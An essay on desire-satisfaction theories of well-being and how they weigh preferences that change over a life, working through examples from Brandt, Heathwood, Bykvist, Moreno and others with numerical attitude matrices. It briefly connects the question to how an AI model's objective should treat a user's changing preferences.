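# Whose preferences count when desires change over time

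## Preferences as a measure of good, and the ways they change

On the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want for its own sake. But someone may want adventure in their twenties and quiet in their sixties, so the theory needs a rule about when a person must hold a desire for it to count. Philosophers have argued over that rule for decades. AI researchers have more recently faced the same question, because a system built to give people what they want has to work from what they want at some point in time.

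### What the theory counts

The theory has several names, including preferentism and the desire-fulfilment theory. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) finds early forms of it in Hobbes and in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles defends it against Socrates. It became influential in the twentieth century, perhaps most of all among economists. A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, thought welfare consisted of states of consciousness and used people's desires only to measure them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated getting what one prefers as the good itself.

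The main rivals to the desire theory are hedonism, on which pleasure is what makes a life good, and objective theories, on which some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Many people are drawn to the desire theory because they think nobody can benefit a person by giving them things that do not interest them and never will. This idea is about whether the person is interested at some time, and it leaves open which time.

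In this sense, a desire is satisfied when what the person wanted happens, even if they don't feel satisfied or never hear about it.

Most desire theorists agree that a stronger desire counts for more, but they agree less about whether a longer-lasting one does. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) finds it plausible that a desire that was someone's strongest for fifty years counts for more than one that was their strongest for five minutes, but he thinks the answer is unclear for weak desires. Theorists also differ over how to use desires to evaluate a whole life. One method adds up every satisfaction and frustration. Another considers only which whole life the person most wants to lead. The two methods can give different answers, since a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction in it. Neither avoids the problem of change, because preferences about one's whole life change too.

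### Changes of means and changes of ends

The usual theory includes the phrase "for its own sake" to exclude things that people want only as a means. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a skiing trip coming up. She has to cancel the trip, it snows anyway, and the snow does her no good. Heathwood notes that this restriction has its own problem, because a father who opens a report card full of A's seems better off for it, even if he wanted the grades only as a means to something else.

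The same restriction helps identify which changes of preference cause trouble. A person leaves home with no wish for an umbrella, sees rain, and now wants one. They wanted to stay dry all along, and only their belief about the weather changed. In the classical models of decision that *Preference Change* describes and then disputes, every change of preference is of this kind. Preferences among means change with beliefs, while what an agent wants intrinsically stays fixed. If people were like that, the timing of their desires would hardly matter, because one could take their fixed wants and use the best available information to work out what would serve them.

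People's fundamental preferences can change over time. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, lists events that typically change them: choosing a career, becoming a parent, fighting in a war, moving to a country with another culture, converting to a religion or leaving one, developing Alzheimer's disease, and growing old. People choose some of these events for themselves, while others, such as being adopted, are chosen for them, and some just happen. Heathwood quotes the moral philosopher Richard Brandt calling this kind of change the fundamental difficulty for the desire-satisfaction theory.

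A common revision to desire theories counts only the desires a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe cherry allergy, would probably stop wanting it if they knew. Bykvist explains that this revision doesn't solve the problem of changing desires, because what a person would care about when fully informed depends on their psychological make-up, which also changes. The same person, fully informed, can still want different things at twenty and at seventy. A theorist could define ideal desires so that they never vary, for example as desires for a fixed set of valuable things in proportion to their value. But then the value of those things would determine what is good for the person, and wanting them would make no difference.

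### Wanting something for another time

A person has a desire at a particular time, and that desire can be about the same time or another. The terms for these cases come from the philosopher R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981). A now-for-now preference is about the time at which the person has it, like the wish during a headache that it would stop. A now-for-then preference is about a different time. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* gives the examples of a patient who wishes that the doctor will tell the truth at tomorrow's appointment and a gambler who wishes they hadn't spent everything on the lottery yesterday. Hare also describes then-for-then preferences, which a person will have at some other time about that other time. If the patient arrives at the appointment and would rather not know the truth, yesterday's now-for-then preference conflicts with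 today's now-for-now preference.

Heathwood presents Hare as counting only now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* presents his view as less settled, since he also wrote that he still believed a full account would give weight to all preferences. To set now-for-then preferences aside, Hare relied on a further requirement that each of us should always have an overriding preference now for satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. Hajdin (1990) quotes this requirement in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory* and remarks that it can easily look ad hoc.

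Some conflicts between earlier and later desires are only apparent. In Parfit's example, someone wants now to swim later, when the Moon rises. They may want this only if they still feel like swimming then. If they no longer do, staying on the beach frustrates no desire. Parfit calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence. He thinks many desires are like this, particularly those whose fulfilment we expect to enjoy, because we won't enjoy it if we no longer have the desire.

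Other desires carry no such condition. Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train who talks about her ambitions and her fears of failing. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that the desire will fade. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. Wishes about what happens after one's death are an even clearer case, at least for someone who believes that death is the end, since that person cannot expect the wish to last until the event. People can tell which sort of desire they have by asking themselves, while they have it, whether they want the thing even if they later stop wanting it. The problem of timing is hardest when a desire passes this test and the person later loses it.

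### One life, or several possible lives

Bykvist distinguishes preferences that change over time from preferences that change across possible worlds, here meaning the different lives a person might lead. His example of change over time comes from Thomas Nagel. A young person prefers their adventurous life to the quiet old age they expect, but once old, they prefer the quiet life to the adventurous one they remember. Both periods happen within one life, and the disagreement is over which is better for the person.

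*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) gives an example of the other sort. Someone considering marriage knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and prefer being married if they don't. Their choice determines both which life they lead and which preference they will have about it. Many real decisions mix the two sorts. A person who becomes a parent will want different things from what they wanted before, and from what they would have wanted at the same age without a child.

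### The attitude matrix

Bykvist's device for keeping track of all this is a small table, the attitude matrix. For a life cut down to two periods of equal length, T1 and T2, it looks like this, with letters where the numbers will go:

| | Life at T1 | Life at T2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes at T1** | a | b |
| **Attitudes at T2** | c | d |

A positive number means that the person favours a period, a negative number means that they disfavour it, and a number further from zero means a stronger attitude. Zero means that the person is neutral. A blank means that they have no attitude at all, as when a child is too young to have any grasp of adult life.

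Each row contains one self's views of every period, so a and b are what the person at T1 thinks of life at T1 and at T2. Each column contains every self's view of one period, so a and c are what the earlier and later selves think of life at T1. The diagonal cells, a and d, are now-for-now attitudes. The other two are now-for-then attitudes, b about the future and c about the past.

Bykvist makes some simplifying assumptions. Each number sums up the person's whole attitude to how their life goes in that period. The attitudes are equally informed and rational, do not conflict with one another within a period, and concern things wanted for their own sake. They are also unconditional, so cell b excludes a wish to "swim at moonrise if I still feel like it".

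The off-diagonal cells need care. In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) considers a young person who loves grapes and knows that they will dislike them in old age. If this person seems to favour having grapes at seventy, they may be thinking only of how much they would like some now, and not care whether their older self has any. A number belongs in cell b as a real disagreement with d only if the young person cares how their older self lives.

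Moreno also gives a numerical version of Nagel's case, in which the young self rates the adventurous period at 10 and the quiet one at −5, and the old self rates them at −3 and 7.

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| **Young self** | 10 | −5 |
| **Old self** | −3 | 7 |

Adding along the rows gives 5 for youth and 4 for old age. On Moreno's reading, these sums measure how well off the person is in each period, given everything they care about at that time. Adding down the columns gives 7 and 2, which measure how good each period is for the person, given every attitude they ever have to it. The diagonal alone gives 10 and 7. Youth scores higher on all three methods here, but by different margins, and with other numbers the methods would also rank the periods differently. Adding the numbers also requires a stronger assumption than comparing which is larger, which is all Bykvist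 needs for most of his argument. To add 10 and −3, one has to suppose that a young person's attitudes and an old person's lie on a common scale with meaningful distances.

The same layout works for the marriage case, with possible lives in place of periods. The rows are the married self and the unmarried self, and the columns are the married life and the unmarried life. In each row, the larger number lies off the diagonal.

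### The candidate answers

We could give up on a single verdict and say that youth is better relative to the young self and old age is better relative to the old self. Bykvist rejects this because nobody could then say whether the person's life was getting better or worse. Each remaining answer picks out certain desires as the ones that count. The table applies these answers to a forty-year-old deciding where to live at seventy.

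| Answer | Desires that count | For the forty-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Past | Those the person had before the choice | What they wanted at twenty for their old age |
| Present | Those the person has when choosing | What they want now for their old age |
| Future | Those the person will have after the choice | What they will want from now on, including any regrets at eighty |
| All times | Every desire the person ever has, with no discount for its date | All of these together |
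| Each desire only while the person has it | Those the person still has when the wanted thing happens | What they will want at seventy for life at seventy |

Temporal neutrality means giving a desire the same weight no matter when the person has it. In Parfit's formulation, a desire may still count for less because it is weaker or because the person regrets having it.

The last answer is easy to confuse with the one that counts present preferences. The two agree on choices about this very moment but can differ on anything later. *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* illustrates the last answer with a person who wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, and who benefits from the fame only if they still want it then. Bykvist's own view, diagonalism, similarly values each period only by the attitude the person has to it at the time.

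Mixed positions are also possible. Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguishes three positions on past desires alone. A theorist can never, always or sometimes treat them on a par with present desires. Two desires are on a par if, when they conflict, only their strength decides between them.

Anyone who writes an objective for an AI has to choose which of a person's preferences count when they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she asks it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Serving what Alice wants could mean either refusing or ordering. The assistant's own actions may also change what she wants, so Carroll and colleagues represent her preferences with reward functions (rules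 that score each step of what happens) that can change along the way.

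## Brandt's objection to adding up the satisfaction of changing desires

Richard Brandt, who had once defended the desire theory, saw changing desires as its fundamental difficulty. His essay "Two Concepts of Utility", in *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (Miller and Williams 1982), explains why he no longer defended the theory.

Exactly when Brandt changed his mind is unclear. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, locates Brandt's desire theory in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt's own note refers to a 1966 article, "The Concept of Welfare", and Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, cites that article and another from 1972. In the 1972 version, a person's welfare was whatever they would most want if they knew the relevant facts and their wants were rational. The 1982 essay grew out of a conference in May 1978, so Brandt probably had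 doubts before his 1979 book appeared.

### Why the theory needs a total

Utilitarians judge acts, laws and institutions by how much welfare they produce. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, there must be an answer, for any two courses of action, to which satisfies a person's desires more. Brandt asks only how one would work this out in principle. He grants the theorist a complete record of what the person wants for its own sake at every moment of their life, with a number for the strength of each desire. The numbers would come from a procedure like John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, which measures preferences by the gambles a person would accept. Brandt leaves aside whether numbers from different ages share a common scale. He objects that even with all the numbers, we wouldn't know which ones to add.

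The difficulty comes from Brandt's definition of a desire as a disposition, which a person can have without feeling anything. Someone who wants a thing tends to do what they think will bring it about, and tends to be pleased to hear that it will happen.

Since desires can also be about the past, a person can want an event for decades before it happens and be glad of it or regret it for decades afterwards. If two desires each stay at the same strength throughout someone's life, the stronger one wins whichever dates we count. But desires fade, grow and reverse, and some, like hunger, come and go in cycles. The total then depends on which dates count, so the theory needs a rule for desires that a person has dropped or has not yet acquired. Brandt considers the possible rules and finds a problem with each.

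### The lexicon and the bicycle

Brandt's main example is a present for his son's twentieth birthday, which is a week away. The son has recently become keen on learning Greek and would like a Greek lexicon. For the same money, his father could buy him a ten-speed bicycle. Brandt supposes that from age six to eighteen, the son's desire for a bicycle had a strength of 10 and his desire for a lexicon 0. From nineteen until some time after twenty, his desire for the lexicon is 15 and his desire for the bicycle is 5. After that, his desire for the lexicon falls to 1 and his desire for the bicycle stays at 5.

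Brandt doesn't calculate the totals, but we can if we assume that the son loses interest in Greek at twenty-one and lives to eighty. We multiply the strength of each desire by the number of years it lasts.

| Desires that count | Lexicon | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at any time in his life | 89 | 435 |
| Those he has from his twentieth birthday on | 74 | 300 |
| Only those he has on the birthday itself | 15 | 5 |

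The bicycle is clearly the better choice if desires over the years count, but the lexicon is better if only desires on the day count. Brandt also distinguishes between desires at the time of the decision and at the time of the event. In this example the two times are a week apart and the desires agree, but they could differ greatly when someone is writing a will.

The result in the last row is also open to doubt, because the son wants to own the lexicon and look words up in it, and that event goes on for years. Brandt suggests that we might then have to average his desire over the whole time he owns the present. On these figures, his desire for the lexicon would average about 1.2 and his desire for the bicycle 5, which would favor the bicycle instead.

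### The trouble with each rule

Brandt calls the rule that counts every date artificial. It gives a gift more value because the son wanted it for a long time, even if he rarely thought about it and never felt frustrated. It also gives weight to years of gladness afterwards in which he never thinks about the gift. Brandt admits that a gift does seem better justified if the person is glad of it for five years rather than for a day. But what a boy didn't want at eight seems irrelevant to what one should give him at twenty, and it would be strange for an adult to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years earlier.

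Heathwood has a simpler example of this problem. Someone has always wanted rock and roll at their fiftieth birthday party, but a week before it they start to prefer easy listening, and they prefer it from then on. If dropped desires count, the host should apparently play rock and roll even though the person no longer wants it. With Brandt's way of adding, and desires of equal strength, someone who had wanted rock and roll since the age of ten would have to live past ninety before the later preference counted for as much.

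We could leave out past desires, but Brandt thinks a desire theorist who does so needs to explain why. If a desire is satisfied whenever its object comes about, an event today can satisfy a desire from twenty years ago, and it isn't obvious why that should count for nothing. Brandt also gives a case, which he credits to Derek Parfit and James Griffin. For most of his life, a convinced sceptic who has rebelled against a religious background wants nobody to call a priest when he is about to die. On his deathbed he weakens, as he had feared he would, and asks for one. If his past desires don't count, we should send for the priest. Brandt says only that some people will not feel comfortable about this, so the case is weaker evidence than the birthday party.

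Another option is to count only what the person wants when we make the decision. In Heathwood's second example, someone wants pushpin, an old children's game, but the desire will last only one more day, and for the rest of their life they will want poetry. Giving them pushpin permanently instead of poetry, as this rule would require, would not make them better off. In Brandt's version, a couple badly want an expensive wedding, both when they plan it and on the day, but afterwards strongly wish they had spent the money on something durable. A rule that counts only their desires at the time of the decision or on the wedding day ignores all the later regret.

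Later desires aren't always decisive either. Brandt imagines giving someone something they like very much and are glad to have for many years. Near the end of their life, they intensely wish they had gone without it and lived a spartan life of intellectual achievement. Brandt still doesn't think the gift was a mistake.

Brandt expects that, in practice, people will sympathize most with the one of these rules that is based on the recipient's priorities at the time of the decision. It lets the giver care about the recipient's past and future as much as the recipient does. But the recipient might want, above all, to get the most desire satisfaction over their whole life. They would then need to know how to add up desires from different times, which leaves the giver with the original problem.

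### Would fully informed desires stay the same?

The economist John Harsanyi, whom Brandt quotes, wanted to count only people's informed preferences, which he called their "true" ones. According to Heathwood (2011), the philosopher Thomas Carson has speculated that such preferences might not change. If so, the theorist could add up the satisfaction of those preferences instead.

Being better informed would prevent some changes of desire. The son might lose interest in the lexicon now if he knew how long it takes to learn Greek. But the person whose taste in music changes at fifty may have been well informed about both kinds of music all along, and, as Heathwood notes, such a change is not incoherent. A theorist could set aside the sceptic's deathbed request as not an ideal desire, but would then have to show that fear or confusion produced it, since a dying man can also change his mind with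 a clear head.

A defender of this reply could include facts about the person's own future attitudes. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) considers a bachelor who favours getting married and then learns that he wouldn't favour it once he was married. He may well stop wanting to marry, because he sees no point in a marriage he won't favour. This works if he wanted to marry only on the condition that he would still favour it, but not if he favours marriage because he believes it is sacred whatever husbands and wives come to feel about it. Similarly, someone may want to be honest and healthy even in a future where they have become dishonest and lazy. Learning that they will change gives them no reason to drop the ideal now, and may make them want to prevent the change. Bykvist's argument is about alternative lives, but it applies equally to the stages of one life, because a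 person can hold an ideal while knowing that they will later abandon it.

If stability is instead part of the definition of ideal desires, Bykvist says these desires become "an idle wheel", because the facts about value have already settled what is good for the person. They could not even break a tie between two careers of equal worth, since the ideal self would be indifferent even if the actual person longed for one of them. Heathwood adds that using facts about welfare to define ideal desires would be circular, since the theory is supposed to explain welfare in terms of desires.

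### Brandt's turn to happiness

Brandt concluded that utilitarians should maximize happiness. On his account, a person enjoys an experience if the experience makes them want to continue it for its own sake, as when the taste of ice cream makes someone want to finish the dish. The stronger that desire is at the time, the more pleasant the experience.

To choose between the lexicon and the bicycle, the father would work out how much happier his son would be with one than with the other at each future moment. He could plot the differences on a graph, above the line when the lexicon would make his son happier and below it when the bicycle would, and compare the two areas. Past happiness is left out because nobody can change it. Later regret counts to the extent that the person feels it. The length of time also matters, but not in the artificial way Brandt complained of, because the person experiences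 every moment that goes into the sum.

Brandt defines enjoyment by what people want, so a desire theorist could reply that his view is another desire theory. Brandt considers this reply and answers that the value belongs to the present experience, while the person wants that experience to continue. He admits that this distinction is subtle and that it would be a mistake to rely on it.

Brandt's disagreement with the philosopher Robert McNaughton shows how close the two theories are. In 1953 McNaughton suggested that one moment is happier than another if the person prefers it for its own sake, without specifying when they must have the preference. Brandt objected that such preferences are not stable. Seasickness, for example, seems less bad to someone planning another voyage than it did on board. The happiness theory therefore had a timing problem too, and Brandt dealt with it by specifying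 that the person must have the preference during the experience itself.

A desire theorist can similarly count what a person wants at the time of the event. Brandt says his happiness theory is rather like this rule. He objected that the rule ignores later regrets, but his own theory also ignores them if the person never feels them. A couple who would regret their wedding if they thought about it, but never do, lose nothing on either view. If they do feel a pang of regret, a desire theorist could count that too, since they want the feeling to stop while it lasts.

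So the happiness theory avoids the timing problem mainly because an experience happens at one time, while a desire can be about any time. But it gives no weight to anything people want apart from experiences. Brandt notes that a person might prefer a successful life to a happy one and be right that the two are different. He also considers someone who enjoys a conversation only because they wrongly believe the other person respects them. For readers troubled by this, he allows that his theory may be only a first approximation.

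### How far the objection goes

Brandt says that he finds none of the forms of the desire theory "very attractive", a milder conclusion than the one Heathwood attributes to him, that every form has an irremediable defect. Brandt also leaves desire theorists a narrower option. They could apply the theory only to desires that stay roughly the same, which may be the most frequent and important ones, and use what the person wants at the time of the decision as a guide. The restricted theory would not cover the sceptic on his deathbed, or anyone else whose basic wants change.

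Brandt shows that "satisfy people's desires as much as possible" is an incomplete instruction until someone adds a rule about time. But he rejects only a limited list of rules, so he doesn't show that no rule will work. For example, he never tests a rule that counts each desire once, at its strongest, which would favour the lexicon by 15 to 10. His examples also vary in strength. The birthday and pushpin cases are hard to resist, but they count only against including dropped desires and against relying on today's desires alone. Heathwood proposes counting a desire only if the person has it when they get what they want. This rule gives the right answer in both cases, and it is close to the one Brandt rejected because of the regretted wedding.

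## Counting a desire only while it is held

Heathwood's requirement, known as concurrence, is that a person benefits only while they both want a thing and have it (Heathwood 2005, *The Problem of Defective Desires*). The benefit is larger if this overlap lasts longer or the desire is stronger during it. How long the person wanted the thing beforehand makes no difference.

In the birthday case, the rock fan no longer wants rock and roll by the time of the party, so the host should play easy listening. In the pushpin case, a permanent supply of pushpin gives the person what they want for one day, while a permanent supply of poetry does so every day after that, for almost eleven thousand days over thirty years.

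Concurrence also explains why people sometimes gain nothing from getting what they wanted. Suppose someone orders a gadget advertised on late-night television but has lost interest by the time it arrives. The desire ended before they had the gadget, so they didn't benefit. If they are instead glad to have it, Heathwood thinks they do benefit, even though the advertisement created the desire. The purchase may still be bad for them overall, for example if they couldn't afford it.

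### Desires about other times

Concurrence is easy to apply when someone wants something to be happening now. Heathwood admits that it is less clear for desires about the future or the past, and he leaves the question open because he prefers a different theory. But the answer matters for Brandt's example of the expensive wedding. If concurrence excludes wishes about the past, the couple's later regret doesn't count, however long it lasts. If they also want a house now and can't afford one, that frustrated desire still counts.

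On a strict reading, a desire affects someone's well-being only if they have it while its object exists or is happening. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, supports this reading with the example of a girl who wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult. Her later success doesn't make her childhood wonderful, and failure wouldn't have made it bad. The example counts against the view Dale Dorsey defends, that people benefit at the time they have the desire. Bradley also finds it odd to say that someone's life is going well now because they are getting things they used to want and no longer care about.

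Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, accepts half of the strict reading. In one example, Gary loves Japanese culture at twenty-one and wants to live in Japan. By his late twenties he no longer cares whether he does, and at thirty his company sends him there for two years. Choo agrees with the strict reading that living in Japan does not in itself benefit Gary.

Choo's other example is Helen, who sang karaoke at university without caring whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks it is good for Helen at fifty if she did, even if she never finds out. On the strict reading, she gains nothing. Choo would therefore count desires about the past while a person has them, but not desires about the future that the person loses before the event. Choo admits that not everyone shares both intuitions. Helen's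 case seems the weaker of the two, because we may be imagining her pleasure at finding out.

Choo also compares distance in time with distance in space. Most desire theorists accept that if someone in Singapore wants their spouse to be faithful, the spouse's having an affair on the Moon is bad for that person. So it seems arbitrary for a gap in time to matter when a gap in space does not. Choo reports that Bradley replies that we think of people as better or worse off at different times, but not at different places. Choo answers that this leaves open whether a desire and its object have to exist at the same time.

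The strict reading also depends on what exactly a person wants. Suppose that in 2025 Eve wants to be pregnant in 2026, and that she will be. One could argue that her desire is already satisfied in 2025, since it is true then that she will be pregnant the next year. Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* shows that if people want dated facts of this kind, concurrence no longer excludes anything, because a dated fact that holds at all holds at every time and so always overlaps with the desire. In the birthday case, the fan's decades of wanting rock and roll would count again.

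To avoid this, a defender of concurrence must hold that people want the event itself. Choo argues for this by extending the example. If it were enough that Eve's pregnancy was going to happen, it should also be enough that her desire was going to exist. Her desire would then have been satisfied in 1999, long before she had it.

Heathwood's preferred theory avoids the problem by making well-being depend on beliefs. On this theory, a person benefits whenever they want something and believe that they have it, had it or will have it. The rock fan benefits for decades from expecting rock and roll at the party, and then for a week from expecting easy listening. Desires about every date count, but only while the person has them. A drawback is that a convincing lie about the music would benefit the fan as much as the truth. Forrester objects that people could then improve their lives by deceiving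 themselves.

### Fleeting, lasting and fluctuating desires

Even when a person still has a desire at the time it is satisfied, its strength at that moment may be a poor guide to how much the person benefits. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, gives the example of a driver in a rage who badly wants to shout at another motorist. The driver may also have wanted for years, though less intensely, to finish writing a book. If only the strength of a desire when it is satisfied matters, shouting benefits the driver more than finishing the book. On this view, finishing the book also benefits the driver less if the desire to finish weakens just before the last page.

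One reply is that a desire can feel stronger or weaker than it is. People rarely feel their desire to keep their job, but it may be very strong, while the urge to shout may be weaker than it seems. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this distinction but thinks it only makes the problem less common, because some brief desires really are strong and lasting ones do fluctuate.

Desires that change while they are being satisfied cause a further difficulty. Someone on a rollercoaster may love the start, dislike the climb and enjoy the end. Heathwood suggests treating this as a series of very short desires, each with its own strength. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this gives far too much weight to activities that take time. If each short desire lasts a second, a ninety-minute football match contains 5,400 satisfactions, while reaching the summit of Everest contains one. The climber may be glad of the achievement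 for years, but a defender of strict concurrence can't easily count this gladness, because it is an attitude to a past event.

Mariqueo-Russell proposes weighing a desire by its average strength over its whole existence and giving more weight to desires that last longer. Each extra year would add less than the one before, so a weak desire could not outweigh a strong one merely by lasting for decades. A theorist can adopt this with or without concurrence. Under concurrence, a desire still has to exist when the person gets what they want, but its earlier and later history affects how much it counts.

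This solution has some odd results. It implies that putting off a satisfaction can increase its value, since the desire then lasts longer. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for ambitions such as climbing Everest, which can become part of who someone is, but with thirst, the discomfort of waiting outweighs the gain. It also implies that a desire that has tripled in strength counts the same as one that has shrunk to a third, if both have the same average strength and duration. Mariqueo-Russell replies that satisfying the growing desire usually feels better, and that people also want to feel good.

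The solution also brings back the problem that Brandt raised with the lexicon and the bicycle. Under simple concurrence, the father should buy the lexicon, because his son wants it more on the day. But over the years in which the son has each desire, its average strength is about 1.5 for the lexicon and 5.9 for the bicycle, and he wants the bicycle for longer. Under this solution, the father should therefore buy the bicycle, partly because of what his son wanted at eight.

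The rule still gives the right answer about the birthday party if the fan no longer wants rock and roll at all. But if the fan still wants it slightly, the rule also counts the forty years of wanting it, until the last trace of the desire disappears. Such a small change in desire shouldn't make such a large difference to the answer.

One could instead count only the desires a person identifies with, as the philosopher Jason Raibley's theory does. This would exclude many passing urges. Mariqueo-Russell objects that babies and many animals have no desires of this kind, so the theory needs a separate account of what is good for them.

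### From single desires to periods of life

Bykvist applies a similar idea to whole periods of a life. Under diagonalism, a period is good for a person if they favour it while they are living it, and bad if they disfavour it then. The stronger the attitude, the better or worse the period. To compare two periods, we look only at the diagonal of the attitude matrix. Bykvist has also used the diagonal to compare possible lives. The counterpart in AI is real-time evaluation, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step.

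Bykvist's first reason for this view is that it gives one answer even when a person's younger and older selves disagree about which period is better. The view counts each self's attitude only toward that self's own period, so the answer doesn't depend on which self we ask.

Bradley also relies on the idea that nothing can be good for a person if it does not appeal to them. He adds that for something to benefit a person at a particular time, it must both happen and appeal to them at that time. A period that someone looked forward to or remembers fondly fails this condition if they felt nothing for it while they were living it.

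Finally, diagonalism works even when the selves cannot understand each other. If the child cannot grasp adult life and the adult cannot remember childhood, both off-diagonal cells are blank. Neither self can then compare the two periods, but we can still compare how much the child favours childhood with how much the adult favours adulthood.

Diagonalism can, however, overrule both selves when they agree. Bykvist gives this example:

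| | Life at T1 | Life at T2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes at T1** | −2 | −4 |
| **Attitudes at T2** | 4 | 2 |

Both selves prefer T1, but the diagonal ranks T2 higher, by 2 to −2. Bykvist thinks this is correct, because the person dislikes T1 and likes T2 while living them. He adds that following the selves whenever they agree can produce a circular ranking. He constructs a three-period life in which the selves at T1 and T2 both prefer T1 to T2, those at T2 and T3 both prefer T2 to T3, and those at T3 and T1 both prefer T3 to T1.

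### Three ways to add up Nagel's case

Moreno accepts Bykvist's matrix but argues that its diagonal leaves out too much. In her version of Nagel's case, the rows measure how well off the person is in each period, and the columns measure how good each period is for them. The diagonal measures how much they favour each period while living it. The last column below gives the total for the whole life.

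| Method | Youth | Old age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 | 9 |
| Columns | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 9 |
| Diagonal | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The row for youth includes the young self's dislike of the old age to come, while the column includes the old self's later disapproval of its youth. The rows and the columns add up to the same total because both include all four numbers. The diagonal total is 8 higher because it leaves out the −5 and the −3.

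Moreno illustrates the difference between rows and columns with someone who receives a watch and a ring when young and keeps both for life. At first they love the watch and dislike the ring, and later the reverse. We add up a row to find how well off the two objects make them while they are young, and a column to find how good the ring is for them over their whole life. These questions clearly don't conflict. They are easier to confuse when we ask about periods of life instead of objects, because a period is both a time when the person has attitudes and something they have attitudes about.

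Bykvist connects the methods to different views of what is valuable when someone gets what they want. If the satisfied attitude is valuable, the value belongs to the time when the person has it, so we add the rows. If the thing they wanted is valuable, the value belongs to the time when it happens, so we add the columns. Bykvist thinks the combination of the two is valuable. When both parts fall within one period, the combination makes that period better.

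### Bykvist's counterexamples and Moreno's reply

Bykvist gives a counterexample to each of the other methods. In the first, the person dislikes the earlier period and likes the later one, and this is true of both selves:

| Against adding rows | Life at T1 | Life at T2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes at T1** | −2 | 2 |
| **Attitudes at T2** | −4 | 4 |

Both rows add up to 0, so the person is no better off at T2 than at T1. Yet they disliked their life while living through T1 and like it while living through T2, and Bykvist thinks their life has clearly improved.

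In the other, the earlier self dislikes both periods and the later self likes both:

| Against adding columns | Life at T1 | Life at T2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes at T1** | −2 | −4 |
| **Attitudes at T2** | 2 | 4 |

Now both columns add up to 0, so neither period is better, although the person again goes from disliking their current life (−2 on the diagonal) to liking it (4). Both examples assume that liking and disliking of equal strength cancel out.

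Moreno replies that "better off at a time" and "a better time for you" mean different things, and that the life in each example improves in one of these senses. In the first example, the columns add up to −6 and 6, so the later period is better for the person, even though they are no better off during it. In the second, the rows add up to −6 and 6, so the person is better off later, even though the two periods are equally good for them.

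Some readers will still feel that the person in the first example is better off later. Moreno suspects that they are imagining selves who don't care about each other's time, like a young person who loves grapes but doesn't mind whether their older self has any. If each self is happy to let the other live as they like, there is no conflict, and the diagonal contains everything that matters. But if the young self does mind how the old self will live, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when asking how well off the young self is.

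Bykvist's definitions exclude attitudes that are only about how something would feel now. But readers may not follow those definitions when they react to an example, so Moreno's explanation of their intuitions could still be right. It is plausible for Nagel's case, where readers can easily imagine a young adventurer who has no real objection to a quiet old age.

Her defence of adding rows is less convincing. She imagines the young self in the first example saying that the knowledge and hope of a better future made life worth living. But the young self has that knowledge and hope at the time, so to test the row method we have to remove them and leave only the later event. Bradley's girl may have no idea whether she will become an astronaut. If we add rows, how well her childhood goes still depends on what happens decades later, which is hard to believe. The diagonal is a better account of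 how someone's life is going at the time.

The column method addresses a real question, but Moreno's practical example of it needs correcting. She considers whether to add a period, with its own self, to someone's life, and takes the total of the new period's column to be the gain to the life as a whole. That is true only if the new self has no attitudes to the other periods. In Nagel's case, youth alone would give a total of 10, and youth and old age together give 9. The column for old age adds up to 2, but including old age lowers the total by 1 because the old self also dislikes the adventurous youth, at −3.

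### The value of a whole life

Bykvist uses the diagonal to measure how good each period is, but he thinks attitudes to other times also have some value. Judging a whole life by the diagonal alone would be a mistake, he thinks, because people care about the order of events as well as about single moments. Someone may want to work hard before receiving recognition, or prefer a relationship that starts badly and ends well to the reverse.

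In one of Bykvist's examples, an author finishes their life's work and immediately falls into a coma, and the manuscript is then published. The author has no attitudes during the coma, so publication can't make that period good for them. Bykvist doesn't think it makes the earlier period better either, but he thinks completing the project should count for something in the author's life. He says the same of an artist who was too depressed to value her achievements and comes to appreciate them when she is older. Her earlier years remain as bad as they were, but her life as a whole is better.

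On this account, a benefit can belong to a life without belonging to any one period of it. Bykvist suggests that the benefit might have no date, or might belong jointly to the time of the desire and the time of the desired event. Choo finds joint dates puzzling, because someone who enjoyed only the first half of a football match did not enjoy themselves during the two halves taken together. Saying that the benefit has no date avoids this objection, but Choo thinks that is odd when the desire and the event both have dates.

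Bykvist leaves open how much these attitudes should count. He suggests that the weight may depend on how long the person had the attitude, how they came to have it, how closely the two selves are connected, and how valuable the attitude's object is. With Moreno's numbers, if frustrated attitudes count against a life as much as satisfied ones count in its favour, the life is worth 17 − 8w, where w is the weight of attitudes to other times. The total is 17 with no weight, 13 with half weight, and 9 with full weight, which is the same as Moreno's total.

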